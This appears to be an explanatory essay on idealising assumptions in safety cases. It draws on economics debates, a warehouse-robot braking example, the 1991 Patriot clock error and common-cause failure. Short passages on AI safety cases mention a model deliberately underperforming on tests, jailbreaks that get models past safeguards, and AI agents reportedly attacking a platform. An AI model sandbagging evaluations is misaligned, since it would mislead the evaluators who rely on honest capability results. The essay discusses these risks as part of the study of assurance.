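# Idealising assumptions in safety arguments: neglecting small factors and misdescribing the domain

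## What is a safety argument, and what does it assume?

A safety argument is reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anyone who licenses a reactor or releases an AI model relies on one, even if nobody has written it down. A safety case is a safety argument written out in full, with its claims, evidence and context, for a decision-maker such as a regulator or a company's board. It always describes the system more simply than it is. For example, it may treat a valve as either open or shut, or treat a test rig as if it reproduced the open sea. An idealising assumption is a statement used in the argument even though it is literally false of the real system. Some leave out a factor whose effect seems too small to matter, while others describe conditions or uses that differ from the real ones.

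The definition of a safety case that the UK Ministry of Defence adopted for its suppliers, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), requires an argument that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The conclusion therefore holds only for that application and environment, and somebody has to describe both. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the conclusion must concern an outcome. It is not enough to show that the design follows a standard or that the team ran the best available tests. Whoever makes the argument must explain why those facts make the risk acceptable, and until then the reader presumes that the system is unsafe.

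### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Such industries had previously assured safety mostly by following design rules. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the new approach, in which the regulator sets goals and the operator has to show how it meets them. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a plant know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules lag behind a fast-changing technology. Other British industries followed after disasters of their own: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Defence, aerospace, car making and healthcare also use safety cases.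 Critics regard safety cases as a source of false assurance.

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, grew quickly from 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI was more guarded in September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

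The term "safety case" covers rather different practices. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design and lasts until the system is scrapped. Feakins and colleagues complain that most work on AI safety cases starts at the point of release and argues from the developer's failure to find anything wrong. They observe that nobody accepts an airliner merely because the test aircraft did not crash; the engineering decisions behind it count as well. An AI developer who can say little about design has to rest more of the argument on tests, and therefore on the connection between those tests and real use.

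### The parts, on one example

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketch a safety case about cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, which rests on the model being too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, also describe arguments that rest on control measures, on the model's trustworthy behaviour, or on the word of credible AI advisers. The top claim in the cyberattack case is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The context defines "deploying", for instance whether customers reach the model through the developer's servers or can download it, in which case nobody can recall it. Three steps then lead from the top claim down to a test score.

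The developer begins by breaking the risk into risk models, each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with little technical skill uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity would. The sub-claim is that the system cannot give this person that much help. But a handful of sub-claims proves nothing about cyber risk as a whole unless the handful is well chosen, and the statement that it is well chosen is a side-claim, also called a warrant: it justifies the step from the lower claims to the higher one. Goemans and colleagues support it by picking the easiest attacks. A system that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. (Novel kinds of attack, which no one can list beforehand, they leave to monitoring after release.)

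Next the developer replaces the real capability with a measurable proxy, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The claim "cannot raise a novice to apprentice level" becomes "does not reach the apprentice's score on these exercises". The side-claim is that failure on the exercises implies failure against a real target.

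Finally, the developer runs the exercises and uses the results as evidence. The results support the claim only if another side-claim holds, namely that the evaluators used good prompts, software tools and extra training to draw out everything the model can do, and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any part of a safety argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that a novice has already used the model to break into a water company. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as errors in the score sheets. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the scores may be right, but the puzzles are nothing like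 a power station's network. Idealising assumptions are mostly open to undercutting defeaters, because every figure in the case may be correct and the conclusion still not follow.

### Where assumptions enter

The first assumptions in a safety argument are in its description of the system and its surroundings. Clymer and colleagues give as examples the claims that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure from human actors, and that companies with permission to retrain the model will keep to the terms of service. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. The description can also become outdated when someone else changes the system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach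 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice.

Any calculation of confidence in a safety argument adds further assumptions. In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues asked how sure one must be of each part of a small argument to be 95% sure of the whole. Their fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each needs a probability *p* with *p*⁷ ≥ 0.95, or about 99.3%. The independence assumption may be false, since one careless team may have produced several of the components, but it hardly affects the result here. The chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, however the failures are related. Confidence in the whole is therefore at least 95.1%, compared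 with 95.2% under independence. Both results depend on the 99.3% figures being right, and Barrett and colleagues conjecture that developers would find confidence that high very hard to reach.

The step from test evidence to a claim about use is harder to bound. Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in an experiment lack the motives of real attackers and work under different constraints. Clymer and colleagues note that evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) than all the model's users combined will after release. They call the general problem distribution shift, which means that conditions in use differ from those in the test.

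An assumption can also enter through the list of ways harm could arise. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, will probably not think of every strategy. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask the developer to show only that the team is "sufficiently competitive" with the people it imitates, which is itself difficult. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so the red team never learns of them. The list seems the most awkward place for an assumption to enter, because a route to harm that is missing from it has no sub-claim and no test, and better testing of the listed routes does not address the omission.

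### Unproven, false or missing

People often use "assumption" for three different things. One is an unproven claim, which may well be true. Goemans and colleagues openly rely on such claims. Their template needs a claim of completeness at several points, and they label it an "assumption unsupported by evidence". One of these, that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, is harmless because any attack that isn't conventional is novel. Another is that poor effort by the evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only important reasons a test would understate what the model can do. That could be right or wrong, and research might settle it.

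An idealisation is an assumption that the people making it know to be false. Barrett and colleagues give an example in the 2025 paper, in an argument fragment with invented details. The claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims cover the activities involved: monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out the emergency shutdown. These do not establish the claim by themselves, so the argument adds a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. If the sub-claims and the side-claim all hold, the model is offline within seven days. Read literally, the side-claim is false, because handing work from one team to another takes some time in any organisation. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many of the seven days the three activities leave for handovers.

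The same fragment measures harm only in money, with a ceiling of $1 billion over the seven days, and doesn't state that deaths are left out. Barrett and colleagues mention the restriction to monetary harm as a doubt that one could add to the case. Until someone adds it, a reviewer who checks the case line by line will find no sentence about the restriction to object to.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) distinguish assumptions from idealisations in much the same way. They say an assumption is useful because it lets the reasoning go forward, "whether or not it is ultimately true". Among idealisations, they single out what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, which are statements known to be false but true enough to aid understanding for a given purpose. The distinction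 matters because more evidence can turn an unproven assumption into a finding but doesn't help with an idealisation, which everyone already agrees is false. For an idealisation, the reviewer has to ask whether the falsehood could change the decision. Reviewers have to find an omission before they can assess it in either way, and Barrett and colleagues suggest prompts for the search, such as whether the case is coherent only because its authors have narrowed the boundary of the system.

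The boundaries between the three shift. In the shutdown example, the developer has tested the emergency procedure and assumes, without proof, that the test represents real conditions. If evidence then emerges that staff will not follow the procedure under pressure, and the developer keeps the assumption because the argument needs it, the assumption becomes a dangerous idealisation. Side-claims can also become omissions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) acknowledges often dropping side-claims from an outline for conciseness, and warns that a real case would have to state and justify them.

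### Why engineers idealise at all

Every safety case contains idealisations. A description of a reactor that left nothing out would be as hard to reason about as the reactor itself, and nobody could collect the data for it. Bloomfield (2025) says in his lecture slides, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, that sensing the exact state of the world is either infeasible or too expensive. Engineers therefore work out an approximate region within which the system can operate safely, and install sensors and guards that keep it there. For example, if a relief valve opens well below the bursting pressure, they don't need to predict the pressure exactly. The safety margin is the gap between the calculated result and the acceptable limit, and it exists partly to allow for what the model leaves out.

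Unlike scientists, engineers can also sometimes change the world to fit their model. Bloomfield illustrates this by contrasting trains with cars. A driver can turn a car in any direction, into any sort of traffic. Rails, signals and fences rule out most of those possibilities for a train, so a simple model of its movements is very nearly true.

AI developers can also build fences of this sort, by restricting who may use a model and what it can reach. But classical safety cases, as Lee and colleagues describe them, depend on a fixed specification, known failure modes and components that give the same output for the same input. A developer of a large AI model has no full specification of its behaviour and discovers many of its abilities only after training, when a test or a user happens to reveal them. An argument about such a model therefore has to use simplifying assumptions where the builders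 of a railway would already have knowledge.

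## How does neglecting a small factor differ from describing the wrong domain?

The distinction between leaving out a small factor and describing the wrong conditions comes from a long dispute about economics. Economic theories include assumptions that nobody believes, such as that a country has no foreign trade or that every market is perfectly competitive. Critics saw this as a reason to reject the theories. Defenders had to explain how a false assumption could be harmless, and they found that false assumptions serve several purposes.

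### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

The American economist Milton Friedman gave the most famous defence of unrealistic assumptions in *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953). He held that, in general, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because an important theory explains a great deal with very little and so has to ignore most of what is true about its subject. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market, he wrote, would have to include the colour of each trader's hair and eyes. No critic wants that, so a critic who asks for more realism needs a way to tell which omissions matter. Friedman thought the only way to tell whether an assumption is a good enough approximation "for the purpose in hand" is to test the theory's predictions. Economists know that a firm's costs matter more than its owner's eye colour because their predictions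 get worse when they ignore costs.

Friedman's physical example was a falling ball. The formula *s* = ½*gt*² gives the distance a body falls in time *t* in a vacuum, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, yet a compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as the formula predicts. The formula fails for a feather, and also for a ball dropped from an aircraft at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there, because the ball reaches its top speed well before it lands. Friedman concluded that one can only ask whether the formula works for a particular body and fall, and that it is foolish to ask whether 15 is close to zero.

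Friedman's test is useful to someone who can drop the ball again. It helps much less with a safety argument, because the prediction is that no serious accident will happen, and the regulator has to decide before anyone can see whether it comes true. In practice the regulator checks whether the new case resembles those in which the calculation has already worked, which means examining the assumptions. The test also treats two different mistakes alike. Someone who underestimates the drag on a ball and someone who doesn't realise the object is a feather will both get a wrong prediction from the vacuum formula, but they need different advice.

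### Musgrave's three kinds of assumption

The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to separate three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is the claim that some factor has too little effect on the result to matter. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies a theory's early development, and the theorist means to drop it later.

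Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, sets out three readings of the instruction "assume that the budget is balanced". An economist who writes it may mean that a government surplus or deficit makes no detectable difference to what she is studying. She may mean that her theory holds if the budget is balanced, and make no claim about other cases. Or she may mean that she will start with a balanced budget because it is easier, and add the deficit later.

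Suppose an economist assumes that the government balances its budget, and the government then runs a large deficit. If she meant that deficits make no difference, the deficit refutes her only if it changes the result. If she meant to restrict the theory to balanced budgets, it doesn't apply to this country but may still be correct about others. If she meant to add the deficit later, the fair complaint would be that she never did, or that adding it brought her no closer to the facts. We need to know which of these she meant before we can assess the assumption.

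Musgrave argued that Friedman's slogan is false for all three kinds. For domain assumptions, the slogan is nearly the reverse of the truth. As Caamaño Alegre reports his argument, a theory with less realistic domain assumptions is harder to test and therefore less significant. A theory that holds only in circumstances that never arise cannot turn out wrong, but it is also of little use. Likewise, a safety case that applied only to factory floors entirely free of dust and water would be of little use because it would cover no factory.

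In *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki (2000) accepted most of this and made it more precise. He separated effects too small to detect from effects too small to matter, which Musgrave had combined in the phrase "no detectable difference". Safety engineers regularly deal with this difference, since four extra centimetres of stopping distance are easy to measure but may be harmless. Mäki also added joint negligibility, which applies to several factors taken together. He sided with Friedman only on heuristic assumptions, which he renamed early-step assumptions. These need not be true, since the theorist intends to replace them.

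### Restating a false sentence as a claim that can be true

Economists may assume in a model that "the economy is closed", meaning that a country neither exports nor imports, although this is plainly false of every country the model is meant for. In a later paper, *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki proposes that the sentence describes an imaginary economy inside the model, not a real country. To find out what the economist claims about the real economy, the reader has to restate the sentence, for example as the claim that foreign trade has negligible effects on the thing under study, given the purpose and the audience. This may well be true even though the original sentence is false. The restatement is about how little it matters that the economy lacks the property the original sentence attributes to it.

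Mäki's way of restating an assumption exposes the economist to more criticism, though it can look like a trick for excusing any falsehood. The restated claim may be false, and someone has to investigate the world to find out. An economist who assumes "the economy is closed" could answer critics by saying that all models simplify, but that reply doesn't defend the claim "trade has negligible effects on inflation in this country", because data on trade and inflation bear on it directly.

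Whether foreign trade is negligible depends on both the facts and the purpose. Suppose central bankers want to forecast inflation to a certain accuracy. Mäki points out that the claim that trade is negligible is then more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, because the American economy depends less on foreign trade. For the United States alone, the claim is more likely to be true if the bankers will accept a rough forecast than if they want a precise one. So nobody can draw up a general list of negligible factors. Catherine Elgin would accept the original sentence as "true enough", whereas Mäki wants a separate claim about the size of the error that is simply true.

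The other restatement, which Mäki calls an applicability assumption, limits the model's domain to economies with no foreign trade or a negligible amount. Economists may turn to it after finding that a factor matters in some places and not in others. For example, a model that ignores fairness may work well enough for many markets but badly for labour markets, where workers care about being treated fairly. The modeller can then keep the model and exclude labour markets from its domain.

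An assumption's wording alone is not enough to determine which restatement is right. Mäki says that a model needs a commentary, in which the modeller explains what the model is for and how its parts relate to the world. In a safety case, the context and the side-claims can provide this commentary. Restating an assumption also requires an explicit sentence to start from, which is one reason Mäki prefers a stated idealisation to a silent omission.

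### Assumptions that only make the problem solvable

Researchers sometimes make a false assumption because they could not do the calculation without it. The philosopher Frank Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, called this a tractability assumption. His main case is the method that the economist Robert Solow used in 1957 to measure productivity growth. Solow took the growth in output and subtracted the growth in labour and capital, each weighted by its share of costs. To find those shares he needed marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, which statistical agencies do not normally publish. He therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, and used prices, which are easy to observe.

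Suppose firms charge 25% more than marginal cost, wages make up 60% of income, and true productivity grows at a steady 1% a year. Labour's share of costs is then 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, but Solow's method uses its share of income, 0.6.

- In a boom, labour per unit of capital grows by 4%, so output per unit of capital grows by 0.75 × 4% + 1% = 4%. Solow's method gives productivity growth of 4% − 0.6 × 4% = 1.6%.
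- In a slump, labour per unit of capital falls by 4%, so output per unit of capital changes by −3% + 1% = −2%. Solow's method gives −2% + 2.4% = 0.4%.

Measured productivity growth rises and falls with the business cycle although the true rate never changes. In the 1980s, the economist Robert Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition that had made the measurement possible, and argued that the cycle in the figures was at least partly an artefact of that assumption.

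Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, maintains that tractability assumptions are not even approximately true, so an economist who wants a true theory will try to remove them. He also distinguishes the false sentence, a first-order assumption, from the reason for using it, a second-order assumption. The sentence may be false without harm as long as the reason is true. For example, if an engineer sets a delay to zero because it is negligible, the delay must actually be negligible.

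People can make the same assumption for different reasons. Hall assumed that productivity growth was constant apart from random variation because he believed that shocks to productivity were too small to matter much. Other economists think those shocks drive the business cycle. Hindriks observes that they could use Hall's equation only to keep the problem tractable, and might refuse to use it at all. One person can also have two reasons for an assumption. Solow assumed that doubling all inputs would double output. He restricted the domain by leaving farming out of his data, apparently because he thought the assumption fit farming worst. For the rest of the economy, he called it practically unavoidable.

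Mäki and Hindriks disagree about what should happen to a tractability assumption after it has been made. Hindriks wanted the category of tractability assumptions to replace Mäki's category of early-step assumptions. Mäki objects that the two categories differ, since an economist may leave out a factor for convenience and later discover that it was negligible all along, in which case there may be no reason to put it back. The reason to put a factor back is evidence that it matters. Mäki seems right, and his point applies to safety arguments too. The fact that the equations could not have been solved without omitting a factor doesn't show whether that factor is trivial or fatal.

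Tractability can explain why an assumption was made, but it cannot justify a conclusion about safety. Mäki's examples "assuming a closed economy makes the problem easier" and "assuming a closed economy helps students" may both be true, but they are about the work of economists. Claims about negligibility and domain are about the economy itself, so they can support a conclusion about it. Similarly, an engineer who ignores a delay because the software cannot simulate it still needs to give a reason to think that the machine will stop in time.

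### The two kinds stated formally

Let *e* be the real size of a factor that the calculation leaves out, and let *R*(*e*) be the risk when the factor is included. The engineer calculates *R*(0) instead. If *L* is the highest acceptable risk, the safety margin is *M* = *L* − *R*(0). The negligibility assumption is

*R*(*e*) ≤ *R*(0) + *M* = *L*.

Putting the factor back would at most use up the margin. If the factor varies in use, the inequality has to hold for every value it takes. Both of Mäki's ingredients are present, because the facts determine *R*(*e*) and people choose *L* according to what they are prepared to accept.

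For the domain assumption, let *D* be the set of conditions for which the engineer derived *R*, and let *U* be the set of conditions in which people will really use the system. The domain assumption is

*U* ⊆ *D*,

which means that every condition of actual use belongs to *D*. There is nothing wrong with making a domain assumption, and a safety case that names its conditions and stays within them has made no mistake. Domain misdescription occurs when the assumption is false, because some condition in *U* lies outside *D*. The formula may still produce a number for that condition, but the number is about a different situation.

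The domain assumption in a safety case differs slightly from the one in economics. Musgrave read the economic assumption as a conditional, that if the budget is balanced, the theory applies. Likewise, "this calculation applies only to dry floors" remains true when the floor is wet. An economist can state the conditional without claiming that any particular country meets it. A safety case reaches a conclusion about a particular machine in a particular place, so it must also claim that the floor there is dry. Here the domain assumption is this added claim, which is false if the floor is wet.

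The negligibility assumption also depends on the domain assumption. The engineer uses the same formula to compare *R*(*e*) with *R*(0), and outside *D* there is no reason to trust the comparison.

### A robot that has to stop

A warehouse robot travelling at *v* = 2 m/s has 0.5 m in which to stop when an obstacle appears. With stopping distance as the measure of risk, *L* = 0.5 m. When the robot brakes, friction between its wheels and the floor slows it at a rate of *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* is 9.81 m/s². A body slowing at a steady rate *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops, so the robot's stopping distance is *v*²/(2*μg*). For a dry floor with *μ* = 0.6, this is 4/(2 × 0.6 × 9.81) = 0.34 m, which leaves a safety margin of 0.16 m.

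The formula assumes that the robot starts to brake the instant the obstacle appears, but the sensor takes 20 milliseconds to respond. In that time the robot travels 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 m, which makes the true stopping distance 0.38 m, still within the limit. The delay would remain negligible up to 0.16/2 = 0.08 seconds, four times the actual delay. So although the sensor doesn't respond instantly, its delay is small enough to neglect.

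The sensor's delay would stop being negligible if the purpose changed. If the operator moves the robot to an aisle where people step out from between the shelves, and the limit becomes 0.35 m, the margin falls to 0.01 m, which allows for a delay of only about 5 milliseconds. Other delays could also matter without any change of purpose. If five components in sequence each took 20 milliseconds, each delay would be negligible alone, but together they would add 0.20 m and bring the total to 0.54 m. This is why Mäki's concept of joint negligibility is useful, and why an engineer who assesses factors one at a time has to keep a running total.

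"The floor is dry" is a domain assumption. If the roof leaks and the coefficient of friction drops to 0.2, the robot needs 4/(2 × 0.2 × 9.81) = 1.02 m to stop, about twice the space it has. The sensor's delay still adds 0.04 m, but the robot no longer has any spare distance to cover it. The claim that delays of up to 80 milliseconds are negligible therefore applies only to dry floors.

More careful modelling of the dry floor would not reveal the problem. The engineer could add the sensor's delay, the slope of the floor and the air resistance, and this would improve the estimate of how far the robot travels on a dry floor, but the actual floor is wet. To discover the water, somebody has to look at the warehouse or ask the people who work there. They may mention the leak, a cleaning crew that mops at six, or condensation near the cold store.

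The remedies differ too. A faster sensor reduces the delay, and a larger margin makes the delay matter less, but neither a faster sensor nor a slightly larger margin is enough for the wet floor. The operator can keep the robot off wet areas, so that its actual use stays inside *D*, or the engineer can make a new argument for a wider domain. For instance, a lower speed limit would cover both conditions, because at 1.3 m/s the robot stops in about 0.46 m on the wet floor, including the delay.

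No floor is perfectly dry, so "dry" needs a threshold. With the 20-millisecond delay, the robot stops in 0.49 m when the coefficient of friction is 0.45, and the safety case could define its domain as floors with at least that much friction. Mäki and Hindriks allow for this when they say that a model applies where a factor is absent or has only a negligible effect. Once the domain has a numerical threshold, misdescribing it can look like another small error, but someone still has to measure the friction in the warehouse because the formula doesn't provide it.

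### How an assumption changes kind under criticism

Musgrave conjectured that an assumption may change kind when critics attack it, from a negligibility assumption to a domain assumption and finally to a merely heuristic one. He warned that people will not notice these changes if they do not distinguish the three kinds.

The same could happen to the robot's safety case. The developer writes "the sensor responds instantly", meaning that the delay is too short to matter. A reviewer finds that some older robots in the fleet have a 120-millisecond delay, which adds 0.24 m to the stopping distance and brings it to 0.58 m. The developer replies that the argument was only ever about robots with fast sensors. The reviewer then finds that the newer sensors also slow down in dusty air, to a delay of 100 milliseconds, which gives a stopping distance of 0.54 m. The developer now says that instant response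 was a first approximation and that the next version will include the delay.

Each answer sounds reasonable and leaves the sentence unedited, but the conclusion now covers much less. At first the safety case covered the whole fleet. After the first answer it covered only the newer robots, and the operator should have taken the older ones out of service. After the second it covers no robot that may have to work in dusty air, because the calculation that would cover it doesn't exist yet. A manager who remembers only that the safety case survived two rounds of review may believe it still covers the whole fleet.

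An assumption can properly change from one kind to another. Caamaño Alegre recounts an example from Musgrave's discussion. Newton at first neglected the planets' pull on one another because he thought it too small to matter. As astronomers' observations became more precise, it did matter, and the assumption became a first step towards a fuller theory that included those forces. Likewise, Mäki treats restricting the domain as a normal response to discovering that a factor matters in some places. Such a change is honest when someone announces it and withdraws the part of the conclusion that no longer follows.

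It also matters whether the later step has already happened. In Newton's case the fuller theory arrived, and anyone could check its results against astronomical observations. Mäki remarks that a modeller whose assumption is criticised may instead promise to relax it later, and that a promise isn't true or false in the way a description is. Economists lose little by waiting for a better model, but a safety case supports a decision to use the system now, and a calculation planned for next year can't support that decision.

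Musgrave offered the slide as a conjecture about economic theory, and the invented robot example does not show how often it happens in safety work. The opposite change also seems possible. An operator who finds puddles on a supposedly dry floor may say that they are too small to matter. This replaces a failed domain assumption with a negligibility assumption, which may be correct but has not yet been tested.

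### Do the two kinds look the same in formal notation?

One objection to the distinction is that it disappears when the assumptions are stated formally. Some philosophers of science write an idealised law as a conditional, with the idealising assumptions in the "if" clause. For the robot, the conditionals would be "if the sensor's delay is zero, the robot stops within 0.5 m" and "if the water on the floor is zero, the robot stops within 0.5 m". These have the same form, so the difference between negligibility and domain might only be a matter of how the author feels about the assumption.

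The notation leaves out the difference because the conditional is only part of what the developer claims. For the delay, the developer admits that the "if" clause is false but claims that the robot will stop within 0.5 m anyway. For the water, the developer claims that the "if" clause is true. A technician who measures a delay of 20 milliseconds therefore hasn't contradicted the developer, but one who finds the floor under water has shown that the developer's claim is false. To test the claim about the delay, the technician puts the measured delay into the calculation and checks whether the result stays within the limit. To test the claim about the water, the technician inspects the floor.

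The objection is right that the wording alone doesn't show which kind of assumption is being made. "The floor is level" could be a negligibility claim or a domain assumption. A one-degree downhill slope lengthens the robot's braking distance from 0.34 m to 0.35 m, so a developer who had such slopes in mind was making a true negligibility claim. On a ten-degree loading ramp, the robot needs 0.49 m to brake, or 0.53 m with the sensor's delay. A developer who meant to exclude ramps was making a domain assumption, which is false if the robot's route to the lorries includes one. Until the developer explains which claim was meant, a reviewer can't tell whether to check it by redoing the calculation or by visiting the warehouse.

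## When does a small factor have a small effect?

Once a developer has made clear that an assumption is a negligibility claim, a reviewer can check it by calculation. The check needs three numbers: an upper bound *E* on the size of the factor, an upper bound *K* on how much the result changes for each unit of the factor, and the safety margin *M*. With *R*(*e*) again standing for the risk when the factor has size *e*,

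|*R*(*e*) − *R*(0)| ≤ *K* × |*e*| ≤ *K* × *E*,

so the claim is sound if *K* × *E* is less than *M*. For the warehouse robot, a delay of 0.02 seconds at 2 metres per second adds 0.04 m, against a margin of 0.16 m.

People who call a factor negligible often give only *E*. But nobody can compare a 20-millisecond delay with a margin in metres without knowing *K*, and *K* can change with the conditions. Suppose a car's speedometer reads 1 km/h too low and the car brakes at 7 m/s². The extra speed lengthens the braking distance by about 0.56 m at 50 km/h and by about 1.44 m at 130 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. An engineer who measured *K* at 50 km/h would therefore underestimate the effect at 130 km/h.

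Engineers usually estimate *K* by sensitivity analysis, which means varying the factor and recalculating the result. The resulting bound, *K* × *E*, can overestimate the effect. If it exceeds *M*, the argument hasn't shown that the factor is negligible, but the real effect may still be small, and a tighter bound might show that.

### Errors that grow while the system runs

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the system's computer handled time.

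The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. According to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, cutting off the remaining digits lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the lost time adds up to about 0.34 seconds.

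The computer used the time to place the "range gate", the region of the sky in which the radar looked for the target next. GAO calculated how far the gate moved from the target as the clock error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

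Army officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The table implies that the margin was about 137 m and that *K* was about 2,000 metres of shift per second of clock error, roughly the speed of the missile. But the clock error grew for as long as the system stayed on, so only a limit on the running time could give it an upper bound *E*.

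The original design more or less had such a limit. The Army built the Patriot to move around Europe, operate for a few hours at each location and shoot at aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. After four hours, the clock error would have shifted the gate for such an aircraft by about 9 m. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in place to defend cities and bases, and the one at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

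On 11 February, two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the Army received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials corrected the software, but they did not use the data to work out when the shift would reach 50% and the system would stop working. That takes one line of arithmetic, 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

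Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, noticed that the rounding error alone couldn't explain the Patriot's failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the computer underestimates both times by the same 0.0001%, it also underestimates the interval by 0.0001%, which is trivial. Skeel found that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine when they adapted the software to fast missiles. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

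The original error had therefore been negligible partly because it occurred on both sides of a subtraction, and correcting only one side made it matter. Better clock software might still not have saved the barracks, since Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Several small factors at once

Different factors can add up just as the ticks of one clock did. If a calculation leaves out several of them, the margin has to be larger than the sum of their possible effects:

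*K*₁*E*₁ + *K*₂*E*₂ + … < *M*.

This is a way to make Mäki's joint negligibility precise. The warehouse robot's five delays would fail this test, although each was negligible alone.

The sum is reliable only if each *K* allows for the presence of the other factors. For example, a small gas leak and a spark can each be harmless alone but cause an explosion together. Someone who tests them separately will find no effect from either, and will wrongly conclude that the two together have none. To find the danger, they need to ask what the leak does when there may also be a spark.

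Adding up the worst cases can also be too pessimistic, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose an engineer fits 25 parts end to end, and the length of each part varies with a standard deviation of 1 mm. If the variations are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √25 = 5 mm. A margin of 15 mm is three standard deviations, so about one assembly in 740 will be too long (assuming the errors follow a bell curve). But if all 25 parts come from one badly adjusted machine and are too long or too short together, the standard deviation of the total is 25 mm, and more than a quarter of the assemblies will be too long. Measuring more parts one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, because each part varies by the same amount in both cases.

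### Failures with a common cause

Independence matters even more when a design relies on a backup. Suppose a plant has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001).

The plant is in danger only if both channels fail. Without any assumption about how the failures are related, we can say only that this happens in at most one demand in 1,000, since the channels might always fail together. Assuming independence lowers that figure by a factor of 1,000. The same assumption hardly affected the answer in Barrett and colleagues' seven-part argument, because a single failure was enough to break that argument.

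Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables several components, such as a flood or a mistake that a technician repeats on both channels. Suppose 5% of each channel's failures are of this kind and the other 95% are independent. The chance that both channels fail is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000509,

or about 51 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the first term. A shared fraction of 5% sounds small, but it has to be small compared with the channels' failure rate of 0.1%, and it is 50 times as large. Even a shared fraction of 0.1% would double the figure for independent channels. Better channels make the assumption more delicate: if each failed once in 10,000 demands, a shared fraction of 5% would multiply the chance of a joint failure by about 500.

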